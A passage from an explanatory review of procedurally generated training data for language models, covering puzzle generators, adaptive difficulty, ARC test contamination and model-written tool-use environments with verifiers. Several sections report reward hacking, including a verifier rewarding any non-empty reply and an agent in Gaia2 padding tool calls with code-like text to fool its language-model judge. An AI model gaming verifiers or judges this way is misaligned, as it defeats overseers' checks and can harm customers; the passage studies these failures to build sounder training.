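| Only the direction that varied little | 0 and 2 | (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 |

The full measure also accounts for the limited number of tasks and examples the model sees. When the researchers trained an ordinary two-layer transformer and changed the test tasks, the full measure ranked the resulting errors almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the rough measure.

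Adding training tasks steadily reduced the error when training and test tasks matched well, but could increase it when the test tasks lay in directions that had varied little in training. This is probably because a model with more training tasks learns more precisely that weights in those directions are close to zero, so it underestimates them when they are large. If something similar holds for other generators, producing more scenarios could make a model worse along an axis that the generator barely varies.

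With few training tasks, the error was lower when those tasks concentrated more heavily on the main directions than the test tasks did, so matching the test distribution is not always best. Letey and colleagues suggest that learning a few directions well is better than learning many weakly. The advantage of concentrating the training tasks shrank as their number grew, and concentrating them too heavily made the error worse.

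### Why the thresholds don't carry over to language models

It would be useful to know how many tasks a language model needs before it learns a general method. The laboratory results do not provide such a number, as the range of thresholds already suggests:

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gibson and colleagues, general method appears | Markov chains | about 94 |
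| Raventós and colleagues, smaller transformer | Weight vectors | about 2,900 |
| Gibson and colleagues, general method lasts | Markov chains | about 7,000 (extrapolated) |
| Nguyen and Reddy | Labelled items | about 10,000 |
| Raventós and colleagues, larger transformer | Weight vectors | 16,384 to 32,768 |

The threshold varies even for a single kind of problem. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics to derive the switch from memorising to generalising in a simplified transformer. In this theory, the number of tasks required grows in proportion to the number of inputs. That agrees with the doubling that Raventós and colleagues measured, but a sentence has no obvious equivalent of the number of inputs.

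*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also points out that researchers use "task diversity" in more than one sense. It can mean the number of distinct tasks of one kind, as in the table, or a mixture of different kinds, such as linear and quadratic regression. Mixing kinds has sped up learning in experiments, but theory does not yet explain when and how it helps.

Raventós and colleagues likewise note that nobody knows how to divide a large collection of text into tasks. The office assistant shows the difficulty on a small scale. By the definition used for the regression problems, its generator produces 1,200 examples of a single task, although the 1,200 messages might seem to correspond to 1,200 weight vectors. Each weight vector is a different rule, which the transformer has to infer from the examples in its input, whereas all the messages follow the same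 rule about account owners.

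## Generated reasoning puzzles for language models

Developers also write programs that generate puzzles to train language models to reason, usually one program for each kind of puzzle. Running a program for longer produces more examples of the same task, and writing another program adds a task, so researchers can vary the number of examples and the number of tasks separately, as they could with the regression problems.

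### Building a puzzle

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print a template for a school arithmetic problem about a cook who peels and then sautés some food. A generator built on this template works in four steps:

1. It samples the numbers. The cook peels between 4 and 15 pieces a minute and sautés 20 to 50 pieces at a time, which takes 5 to 20 minutes. The total is between 60 and 200 pieces, and both the peeling rate and the batch size must divide it evenly. Suppose the generator draws 5, 40, 12 and 120.
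2. It produces the text, adding a name and a food: "Claire peels 5 onions a minute and sautés them in batches of 40, which take 12 minutes each. How many minutes does she need to peel and sauté 120 onions?"
3. It computes the answer, 120/5 + (120/40) × 12 = 24 + 36 = 60.
4. A verifier finds the last number in the model's reply and gives a reward of 1 if it is 60 and 0 otherwise.

These ranges allow 2,096 combinations of numbers, and wider ranges would allow as many as needed. A model therefore can't do well on fresh puzzles by recalling answers. But the same formula solves every puzzle, so a model can learn to pick out the four numbers and apply the formula without working out why it is right. If a new question said that the onions came ready peeled, the right answer would be 36, but the learned formula would still give 60. Testing the model on more puzzles from the same template would not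 reveal this problem.

### Reasoning Gym

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) presents a library of more than 100 puzzle generators, each with its own verifier, in areas such as algebra, logic, graphs and games. A developer can change a puzzle's difficulty (such as the number of nodes in a graph), structure (such as the depth of a proof) or style (such as the names of variables).

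The researchers measured transfer within each family of puzzles by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on several kinds of puzzle and testing it on another kind from the same family. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra, from 52.3% to 59.7% in algorithms and from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic. The gains were smaller in cognition, a family that includes pattern recognition (40.3% to 42.3%), and in games (0% to 3.3%). Each test had only 50 problems, so the last two gains amount to one or two problems.

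They also trained models on one family and tested them on others. These are some of the results, as percentages:

| Tested on | Before training | After training on another family |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 (algorithms), 45.6 (games) |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 (algorithms), 6.8 (games) |
| Cognition | 11.6 | 24.9 (logic), 24.7 (games) |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 (algebra), 7.6 (logic) |
| ARC (coloured-grid puzzles) | 6.5 | 4.2 (algebra), 4.3 (games) |

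Training on games barely helped with games but nearly doubled the score in algebra. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that games teach a model to satisfy several constraints at once, which is also useful elsewhere. A more mundane explanation is better formatting, which earned a small extra reward in training and which the models learned within the first few steps. If a verifier can't find the answer in a badly formatted reply, better formatting alone will raise accuracy in every family. But that would not explain why the ARC scores fell, so the models probably learned both formatting and constraint satisfaction. Comparing them with a model trained only on the format would show how much of the gain came from formatting.

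The results on outside benchmarks are mixed. After training on generated mathematics puzzles, Qwen improved from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, a gain far larger than chance would explain. But Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both models gained half a point, with a standard error of more than a point.

### RLVE: difficulty that follows the model

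A fixed difficulty setting wastes much of the training. If a model's replies to a problem are all correct or all wrong, none scores above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, wrote 400 generators with verifiers, which they call environments, and made each one adjust its difficulty to the model:

1. Every environment starts at level 0, the easiest.
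2. It draws the level of each new problem at random from a range, which at first contains only level 0.
3. It counts the model's attempts at the top level of the range. When there are eight times as many attempts as there are replies per problem, it calculates the share of correct ones. If the share is at least 90%, the top level rises by one. The count then starts again.
4. The range never covers more than four levels, so the easiest ones drop out as the top level rises.

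Suppose the model writes 16 replies per problem, so a check happens after 128 attempts. If 118 are correct (92%), the top level rises, and if 110 are correct (86%), it stays the same. When the top level rises from 3 to 4, level 0 drops out. The top level never goes down, whereas the algorithm that widened the robot hand's randomisation ranges also moved its bounds back when performance fell.

The levels mean something different in each environment. In one for sorting numbers, the list has roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers at level d, so it grows from 3 numbers at level 0 to about 20 at level 20. For a list of N numbers with x of them in the right position, the reward is

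$$\left(\frac{x}{N}\right)^{10}$$

If the model swaps two numbers in a list of ten, eight are still in the right position and it earns only 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The high power keeps the reward for nearly correct lists low but still gives the model some credit for getting closer.

A verifier doesn't always have to solve the puzzle. To produce a Sudoku, the generator blanks out cells in a completed grid, and the verifier only checks the rules, so it accepts any valid solution. For integration, the generator differentiates a function it has made up, and the model has to integrate the result. The verifier then differentiates the model's answer and compares it with the original problem. Developers can thus generate problems they have no practical way to solve directly.

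Zeng and colleagues compared adaptive with fixed difficulty by training a model on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. With difficulty fixed at levels 0 to 1, the model soon got everything right and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, most problems were too hard. The fixed range of 0 to 20 matched the test exactly, but adaptive difficulty did about as well or better without that advantage. When they trained models on 256 environments at once, the top difficulty levels after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12 across environments, so no single fixed range would have suited them all.

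### More puzzles or more kinds of puzzle

Zeng and colleagues trained four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments to separate the effect of more kinds of puzzle from the effect of more puzzles. Each larger set contained the smaller ones. They tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 environments kept out of training, and every model did better when trained on more environments. Because a single environment could produce unlimited problems, the improvement must have come from the extra kinds. Unlike the small transformers trained on regression problems, these models showed no threshold that a developer could use to decide how many kinds are enough.

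The 50 held-out environments came from the same hand-written collection as the others, many of them adapted from programming competitions, so they are a fairly easy test of transfer. The outside benchmarks are a harder test. Zeng and colleagues started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained on about 136,000 problems until it stopped improving. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average score across six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computation (3,600 GPU hours, compared with 1,100).

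This comparison favours the environments, because almost any new material might help a model that has exhausted its old training set. A fairer comparison started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had not been trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. With the same set-up, training on the 400 environments gave an average score about 2 points higher than training on 103,000 difficult mathematics problems. Results were better on programming and logic and about equal on AIME, a mathematics competition. So the puzzles seem to be good training material even for a model that has not run out of other problems, but the advantage is modest.

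### Training on the answers instead of rewards

Models can also learn from generated puzzles by imitating correct answers. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) built 50 generators for this purpose in *REASONING CORE*. The model sees a puzzle and learns to reproduce the correct answer, which is usually short, such as a number, a label or a plan. The same amount of computation covers many more puzzles than it would if the model had to write and score several replies to each one.

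Many of these generators also invent the rules, so a model can't rely on the rules it learned from an earlier puzzle. For example, a planning generator makes up the possible actions and what each one requires, whereas simpler generators rearrange blocks under fixed rules.

They trained SmolLM3-3B-Base on a mixture of web text and instructions and replaced a fifth of the training text with puzzles from one of four collections. They then tested it on DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic on a passage of text), LogiQA (logic questions), ARC-Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC grid puzzles) and the algorithmic part of BIG-Bench Hard. These are the average scores over five runs:

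| Puzzles added | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 |

Only the improvements on DROP are large. Reasoning Core's other gains are between 0.6 and 1.7 points, not much more than the variation between runs, and the other three collections lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard. Sileo and colleagues developed their generators using a different part of BIG-Bench Hard, which may have given them an advantage on that benchmark.

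Their evidence on breadth comes from an attempt to narrow Reasoning Gym. They trained a small model briefly on each kind of puzzle, then trained the larger model on only the 50 kinds that had helped the small one most. The larger model did better on LogiQA than with the full collection but worse on most other measures. This suggests that breadth helps, though the 50 kinds may have been poorly chosen. They also ranked the kinds of puzzle by how much each helped two small models from different families, and the two rankings put only about 70% of pairs in the same order.

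Sileo and colleagues also tried training on worked steps. To find the shortest path through a graph, for example, the model learned to reproduce every step of a standard search algorithm before giving the answer. The steps were correct, but models trained on them did worse than models trained on the answers alone, even when the researchers matched the amount of training or shortened the steps. They tested this on only a few kinds of puzzle and don't claim that worked steps are harmful in general. The training mixture already contained ordinary step-by-step explanations.

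### Errors in generators and verifiers

Puzzles generated by a program can have wrong answers. Sileo and colleagues checked their own generators with language models and human reviewers, corrected the errors, and then applied the same procedure to the other collections. They confirmed serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym generators and in nine SynLogic generators.

One Reasoning Gym verifier is supposed to check whether a model correctly predicts if a simulated pattern will die out, but it gives full credit to any reply that isn't empty, so reinforcement learning with it would reward the model for writing anything at all. A SynLogic generator makes a number grid and adds "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells, but it chooses the signs at random, regardless of the numbers. With the usual four signs, only (1/2)⁴, or one in 16, of the stored solutions obey all of them. A model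 that imitated these solutions would learn to ignore the signs.

The comparison is weak evidence of which collection is best, because Sileo and colleagues had corrected their own collection throughout development. Zeng and colleagues wrote their 400 environments by hand because, when they tried using language models, the puzzles were sometimes ambiguous and the verifiers unreliable.

### Does the training add skills?

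Some experiments found much less transfer than Reasoning Gym did. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a model trained on logic problems reached about 97% on a logic test, while models trained on other subjects mostly stayed at around 30%. On a puzzle test, a model trained on puzzles reached about 30%, and training on mathematics, science or logic brought little or no improvement. The paper suggests that transfer was limited because logic and puzzles are rare in the text that models learn from first, so models need direct practice at them.

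*GlyphBench* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Training a model on its 100 generated games raised the model's average score on new instances of those games from 0.012 to 0.319. The skill also carried over to 31 outside reasoning tasks better than training on 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems did. But each game can produce new instances, unlike a fixed set of 100 problems, so the comparison doesn't show that games are better training material than mathematics.

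Even where transfer is clear, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it use abilities it already had. One way to investigate is to allow many attempts per problem and count the problem as solved if any of them succeeds. Suppose an untrained model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and a trained one in 60%. With 32 attempts, the untrained model has a chance of

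$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 81\%$$

and the trained one is almost certain to succeed. The untrained model nearly catches up, so in this case training mostly made an existing ability more reliable. If the gap stayed wide after many attempts, training would look more like the source of a new ability.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that was trained only on logic puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The share of hard olympiad mathematics problems it solved within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. This is good evidence that training on puzzles helped with mathematics. It is weaker evidence that the model gained a new ability, because it may already have been able to solve the additional problems, but too rarely to show in 32 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has only a 3% chance of succeeding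 within 32. Some of the gain may also have come from the imitation stage.

Adaptive difficulty makes it harder to distinguish a new skill from an old one applied more reliably. At each step, reinforcement learning can only favour replies the model has already produced. But a model that learns to sort lists of five numbers will start to sort some lists of six correctly, and after enough levels it can sort lists it would almost never have sorted before. Whether this counts as a new skill is partly a matter of definition.

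### Using variants to detect memorisation

Researchers tested language models on generated variants of existing questions before training on such variants became common. The GSM8K benchmark is public, so a model may have seen its questions and answers in training. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found that scores were consistently lower on the variants, and argued that the models did not really reason.

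Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models. The 5,000 variants come from only 100 templates, so a model that finds one template hard will probably fail many of its variants. Treating these failures as independent exaggerates the evidence. When they allowed for this, the change between originals and variants was statistically significant for only eight models. For five of those eight, it was not significant with any of four other prompt wordings.

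They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the original questions. To measure this, they added up the logarithms of the numbers in each question:

$$\gamma = \sum_n \log_{10} n$$

In the cook's problem, the values 4, 20, 5 and 60 give a γ of 4.4, while 10, 50, 20 and 200 give 6.3. Both versions require the same reasoning, but the second involves harder arithmetic. Differences in γ accounted for about half of the remaining significant cases. The generator had varied the difficulty of the arithmetic, which its developers had meant to keep constant, and this caused part of the drop they had attributed to memorisation or weak reasoning. Several models still did worse on the variants, so the original finding holds, but much more narrowly.

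Mondorf and colleagues search for the variants of a problem template that a model is most likely to get wrong. They treat a variant as difficult if the model's reply to it lies far, in the model's internal representation, from its correct replies to other variants. On GSM-Symbolic problems, one model's wrong replies lay further away than its right ones 80% of the time. The search changes one name or number at a time and keeps the variants rated most difficult. Accuracy fell by up to five times as much on these variants as on randomly chosen ones.

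A search for failures finds more of them than a random sample would, so these drops reflect worst-case rather than typical performance. They matter most when a single failure has serious consequences. Mondorf and colleagues also fine-tuned models on variants of different difficulty, and the harder variants improved robustness more consistently.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) brings the templates to other languages. An earlier test with a similar name translated only a fixed set of variants, so it could leak into training data like any other fixed test.

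The templates can also leak into training data. Reasoning Gym includes a version of GSM-Symbolic, which *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses as one of its tasks. Once a model has trained on the templates, a good score on new names and numbers shows only that it can handle those 100 problems.

### ARC: practice on copies of a test

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1, a test he published in 2019, to be impossible to prepare for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People made all the puzzles, and each has a different rule.

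Developers soon found ways to generate more puzzles. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the re-arc project wrote a generator for each public training puzzle, which produces new grids with the same rule. BARC used a language model to write generators for new rules. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, trained a model on 3.26 million samples, including altered copies of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVARC won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, with 24% of the private puzzles correct. The model also trained briefly on each test puzzle's examples before answering, so the generated puzzles were not the only reason for the win.

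Generated puzzles seem to help more when they closely match the test. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) compares sets of generated puzzles while keeping the network and training the same. Generated copies of ARC-AGI-2's training puzzles improved the network's score on ARC-AGI-2 clearly more than copies of the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles did.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that training on generated puzzles has undermined both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The private test puzzles resembled the public ones, and a program can check any answer. A developer can therefore have a model repeatedly invent puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass the check. After millions of puzzles, hardly any rule in the private test would be very different from one the model had practised, so keeping the test secret doesn't help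 much.

The Foundation believes this has happened with leading commercial models, by accident or on purpose. Its published evidence is one detail in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as digits. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, but the model's reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show that Google generated more of them, because the public puzzles and online discussions of them could be enough to explain it. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much the practice raised scores.

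The Foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose goals and rules the player has to discover. It has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the private games use mostly different mechanics so that copies of the public games would be poor preparation. The Foundation also tries to keep systems trained on generated lookalikes off its official leaderboard, which is harder to enforce because it requires knowing what a developer used for training.

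## Generated workplaces for tool-using agents

Language models increasingly work as agents that call tools, which are functions that look up or change information, such as one that cancels a booking. An agent's task usually ends with a change to someone's records, rather than with an answer that a program can check directly, as in a puzzle. Training an agent therefore requires records, tools that change them, and a way to tell whether the change was right.

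An agent makes thousands of clumsy attempts during training, so live company systems, like real robots, are a poor place to train it. People can build practice systems by hand, but this is slow, and τ²-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has only three such systems. A language model can also simulate a system by making up each tool's response, but it may contradict its earlier responses. Several groups have instead had a language model write the whole system as a program, which keeps consistent records.

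### From a refund policy to a reward

An imaginary travel agency shows how this works. The steps are roughly those of Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, with written business rules as in the work of Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*. The language model that acts as the generator does the following:

1. It describes the business and its rules. The agency refunds the full price if a customer cancels at least seven days before departure, and half the price after that.
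2. It writes requests, such as "Please cancel my trip to Lisbon and refund whatever I'm owed."
3. It designs a database and fills it with the records that the requests need. Ana has a €400 trip to Lisbon that leaves in four days and a €300 trip to Porto next month.
4. It writes tools that list bookings, cancel them and issue refunds. The agent can reach the database only through these tools.
5. It writes a verifier that inspects the database after the agent has finished. Here it checks that the Lisbon trip is cancelled, that Ana's refund is €200 and that the Porto trip is unchanged.

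Because the verifier tests the final records, it accepts any sequence of steps that leads to the right result. Song and colleagues use the share of checks passed as the reward, so the agent gets credit for partial progress. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) uses an all-or-nothing verifier.

| What the agent does | Checks passed | Reward by share | All-or-nothing reward |
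|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels Lisbon and refunds €200 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancels Lisbon and refunds €400 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Nothing | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 |

An agent that does nothing still earns a third of the reward by share, because it leaves the Porto trip unchanged. To avoid verifiers that reward inaction, Szot and colleagues keep a task only if its verifier rejects the untouched database and accepts the database after a reference solution has run.

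### Results on tests built by others

The Chinese company DeepSeek used generated environments to train one of its main models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a generator that writes each task together with a solution and a verifier, revises them until the solution passes, and then makes the task harder. In one example, the agent plans a three-day trip without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, on a budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Checking such a plan is much easier than finding one.

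The table compares this collection with two whose creators trained small open models from the Qwen3 family.

| Collection | Environments | Tasks | How the researchers checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 1,827 | 4,417 | The solution passes the verifier, and the model succeeds at least once in 100 attempts |
| Song and colleagues | 191 | about 7,000 | At least 85% of 100 test calls to the tools behave as expected |
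| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 10,000 | The code runs, after up to five rounds of repair |

DeepSeek's researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on the generated tasks alone, and it improved substantially on τ²-bench and on two tests that use real-world tools. A related model, whose reinforcement learning covered only search and programming, did not improve on them.

Song and colleagues first trained models to imitate a larger model in 140 environments and then used reinforcement learning in the other 51. The 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B improved from 28.9% to 41.9% on the multi-step part of BFCL, a test of whether models make the right tool calls.

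Wang and colleagues used only reinforcement learning, on 526 of their environments and 3,315 tasks. They compared the result with Song and colleagues' model and with one trained while GPT-5 played the part of the system. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B, as percentages:

| Training | BFCL, all parts | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe (real online services) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.83 | 26.44 | 6.70 |
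| GPT-5 plays the system | 52.53 | 31.30 | 6.15 |
| Song and colleagues | 36.83 | 39.39 | 5.59 |
| Wang and colleagues | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |

Song and colleagues' model did best on τ²-bench. Their generator took its themes from existing collections of tasks, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these overlap with τ²-bench. Training environments may not need to resemble the test closely, though. When Song and colleagues trained a model on the half of their environments most similar to BFCL's, it did about as well on BFCL as one trained on the least similar half.

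The large BFCL gain in the last row of the table comes mostly from easy tasks. The score rose by 26.7 points on tasks that need few tool calls and by only 1.1 points on those that need the most. This is a little disappointing, since the generated tasks took a strong model 8.5 steps on average. The training seems to have made single calls more reliable but helped little with long tasks.

Wang and colleagues' tasks never called for a refusal, and their reward penalised replies without a proper tool call. On the part of BFCL that tests whether a model avoids calling unsuitable tools, Qwen3-8B fell from 76.4% to 70.8% after training, although the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models barely changed. Song and colleagues' imitation data had no cases where a necessary tool was missing, and training on it did not improve Qwen3-8B's score on such cases.

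### More environments or more examples

These results don't show whether the models benefited from the variety of the environments or from the amount of practice. Scores usually rise with the number of environments, but more environments often bring more training examples too, as they do in Song and colleagues' curve. To separate variety from volume, researchers have to hold the total amount of data fixed.

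*Terminal-Universe* (2026) generates environments for agents that work at a computer's command line. A model trained on the base set of 17,558 environments, each with one request and one worked solution, scored 53.2 on Terminal-Bench. The researchers then tested three ways of doubling the set. Adding new environments raised the score to 56.0, adding a second request to each environment raised it to 53.8, and adding a second solution to each request raised it to 53.9. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which generates mock websites, also reports a modest gain from spreading 3,000 recorded attempts over 80 environments instead of 10.

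Szot and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment. They generated 64 apps, such as shops and fitness trackers, and trained 849 models of four sizes to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts. They could set four quantities separately:

- A, the number of apps;
- T, the number of requests per app;
- S, the number of different starting databases for each request;
- D, the amount of data in each database, most of it irrelevant to the request.

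The number of tasks is A × T × S. With S fixed at 1, the researchers could spend the same number of tasks on a few apps or on many. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the better choice depended on the total:

| Total tasks | With 8 apps | With 64 apps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64 requests per app | 8 requests per app | 8 apps |
| 4,096 | 512 requests per app | 64 requests per app | 64 apps |

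Variety therefore helped only once there was enough data for each app. Szot and colleagues suggest that a model with little data gains more by practising on a few apps. Similarly, in the regression experiments, concentrating a small number of training tasks on a few directions lowered the error. Even 1,024 requests per app used only about half of a typical app's tools, so a lack of material does not explain why training on the 8 apps fell behind.

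The number of starting databases followed the same pattern. One database per request was best for up to 512 tasks, two between 512 and 4,096, and four beyond that.

The researchers summarised all this in a formula for a model's score on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A \cdot S \cdot D)\big) \times \sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the researchers fitted c₀, c_A, b₀, b_T and ν to the results. The left-hand factor is a ceiling that depends on apps, databases and irrelevant data. The right-hand factor is the fraction of that ceiling the model reaches, which depends on the number of requests per app. More requests can bring a model closer to the ceiling but cannot raise it. When the researchers fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict the results of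 larger ones, its average error was 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula that used only the total number of tasks.

They then compared two sets of 32,768 tasks. One had 32 apps with 1,024 requests each. The other had 64 apps with 128 requests each and four databases per request. These are the success rates of the 9-billion-parameter model, as percentages:

| Training | AppWorld | ASTRA-Bench | BFCL, multi-step | New apps from the same generator |
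|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 71.8 | 39.3 | 1.5 |
| 32 apps | 53.0 | 74.2 | 47.5 | 56.0 |
| 64 apps | 56.2 | 75.5 | 49.9 | 63.0 |

The model trained on the more varied set scored 7 points higher on new apps from the same generator, but only 1.3 to 3.2 points higher on tests built by others. These differences may overstate the effect of variety, because the databases in the more varied set also contained more irrelevant data. Training on either set produced most of the improvement over the untrained model.

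Variety made a larger difference in an experiment with real tools. In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model use real tools and then write questions that the results answered, which guarantees that every question has an answer. Training on 12,000 examples from four fields, including finance and medicine, beat training on 48,000 web-research examples that used only search and browsing. But the two sets differed in the kind of task as well as in variety, and several of the tests required specialised tools.

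Chen and colleagues ran a second, fairer comparison, in which two training sets both grew from 12,000 to 48,000 examples. The examples added to one set used new combinations of the same finance tools, and those added to the other brought in tools from new fields. The new combinations improved results slightly and then stopped helping, while the tools from new fields continued to improve them.

### Generators that repeat themselves

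A language model that writes thousands of scenarios tends to reuse the same few names, plots and phrases. Chen and colleagues describe one form of this, topic collapse, in which a generator keeps returning to common, generic subjects. To counter it, they give the generator a specific starting point each time, such as the cancer drug erlotinib instead of "medicine". They pick each starting point at random from about 5,000 per field, and also randomly select the available tools and a few example questions.

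They measured the variety of the solutions by counting distinct sequences of tool calls. A set of 48,000 web-research solutions contained 1,231 distinct sequences, compared with 25,084 in the same number of solutions from their own method. Much of this difference must come from their method having 373 tools instead of two, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the random starting points.

Wang and colleagues instead removed repetition after generation. They converted each scenario description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and discarded near-duplicates. They also capped the number of scenarios in overrepresented categories. In the resulting 1,000 environments, average variety stayed stable as the collection grew, and no code function appeared in more than one environment. These figures describe only the filtered collection, so they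 don't measure how much the filtering helped.

Such measures can also miss a repeated plot. The office assistant's messages would probably score as varied, even though every impostor is in a hurry.

Szot and colleagues' extra databases vary the records behind a request while its wording stays the same. If Ana's trip leaves in four days in one version and nine days in another, the same request calls for different refunds, so an agent can't learn to always refund half. Using four databases per request worked well in large training sets, which is some evidence that this variation helps, although it doesn't isolate the effect of any one feature of the records.

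### Tasks that nobody can complete

Software written by a language model has bugs, and some make a task impossible. The agent then fails whatever it does, and training may discourage behaviour that was correct. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that agents could complete only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, model-written web environments. Simple rule-based checks missed faults that blocked a task partway through, and a single review by a language model also left many faults in place. Agents trained in thoroughly checked environments did better than agents trained in the unchecked ones, at least in new generated environments of the same kind.

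Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 environments from their own collection and 100 from Song and colleagues'. The models found bugs in most environments from both collections. These bugs blocked 12% to 14% of tasks in Wang and colleagues' environments and 47% to 57% in Song and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues set up the comparison themselves, so it was not independent. However, a plausible reason for the difference is that Song and colleagues had tested individual tool calls, and a task can be impossible even if every tool works, for example because the customer's booking is missing.

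Broken tasks are easy to mistake for hard ones. Between 24% and 28% of Wang and colleagues' training tasks remained unsolved throughout training, depending on the model. They take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but by their own estimate some must be blocked. DeepSeek keeps only tasks that are solved at least once in 100 attempts, which removes impossible tasks and any that are too hard for the model. This filter doesn't remove tasks whose verifier is too lenient, because those are easy to pass.

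### Verifiers with mistakes

A verifier can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests verifiers written by language models and finds that 88% to 96% of wrongful rejections come from verifiers that reject everything. Such verifiers are easy to catch by running one correct solution, as Szot and colleagues do. Other mistakes appear only when an agent works differently from the reference solution. One verifier rejected an agent for a harmless lookup because the tool it used was not on the verifier's list of permitted tools. *VerifierBench* therefore recommends testing verifiers on several acceptable ways of doing a task.

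Wrongful acceptance is more dangerous in reinforcement learning, because an agent that happens to trigger it is rewarded and learns to trigger it more often. If the travel agency's verifier checked only that Ana had received a refund, an agent could learn to refund the full price to everyone. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent learned to fill its tool calls with text resembling complicated code, which led the language model judging part of its work to accept wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing the verifier on many unusual inputs before training to find such gaps.

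According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), language-model judges tend to accept wrong answers, while rule-based checkers tend to reject right ones. Wang and colleagues combined the two by having GPT-5 read both the agent's actions and a program's report on the changes to the database. They trained Qwen3-8B with each kind of verifier:

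| Verifier | BFCL | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 55.46 | 26.44 | 10.62 |
| Program only | 60.00 | 29.59 | 5.59 |
| Both | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |

The combination did best on all three tests, probably in part because the judge could recognise failures caused by the environment. When the researchers had another model, GPT-5.1, judge the same attempts five times, about 9% of its verdicts changed. This is fairly consistent, but a judge can make the same mistake every time.

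Running the code cannot catch a mistake that the solution and the verifier share. Suppose the generator implements "at least seven days" as "more than seven days" in both programs. For a trip exactly seven days away, the solution refunds half the price, the verifier accepts this, and training teaches the agent to underpay the customer. DeepSeek's original procedure would not catch this, and it also allowed the generator to resolve a disagreement by changing the verifier instead of the solution. The newer procedure in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has several agents attempt each task. A separate agent then looks for factual errors, mismatches between the task and its checks, and ways to cheat, and another agent repairs what it finds. The checking agent may catch the wrong deadline, but if it uses the same language model as the generator, it could make the same mistake.

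## Ethical dilemmas for Claude: training near the test and far from it

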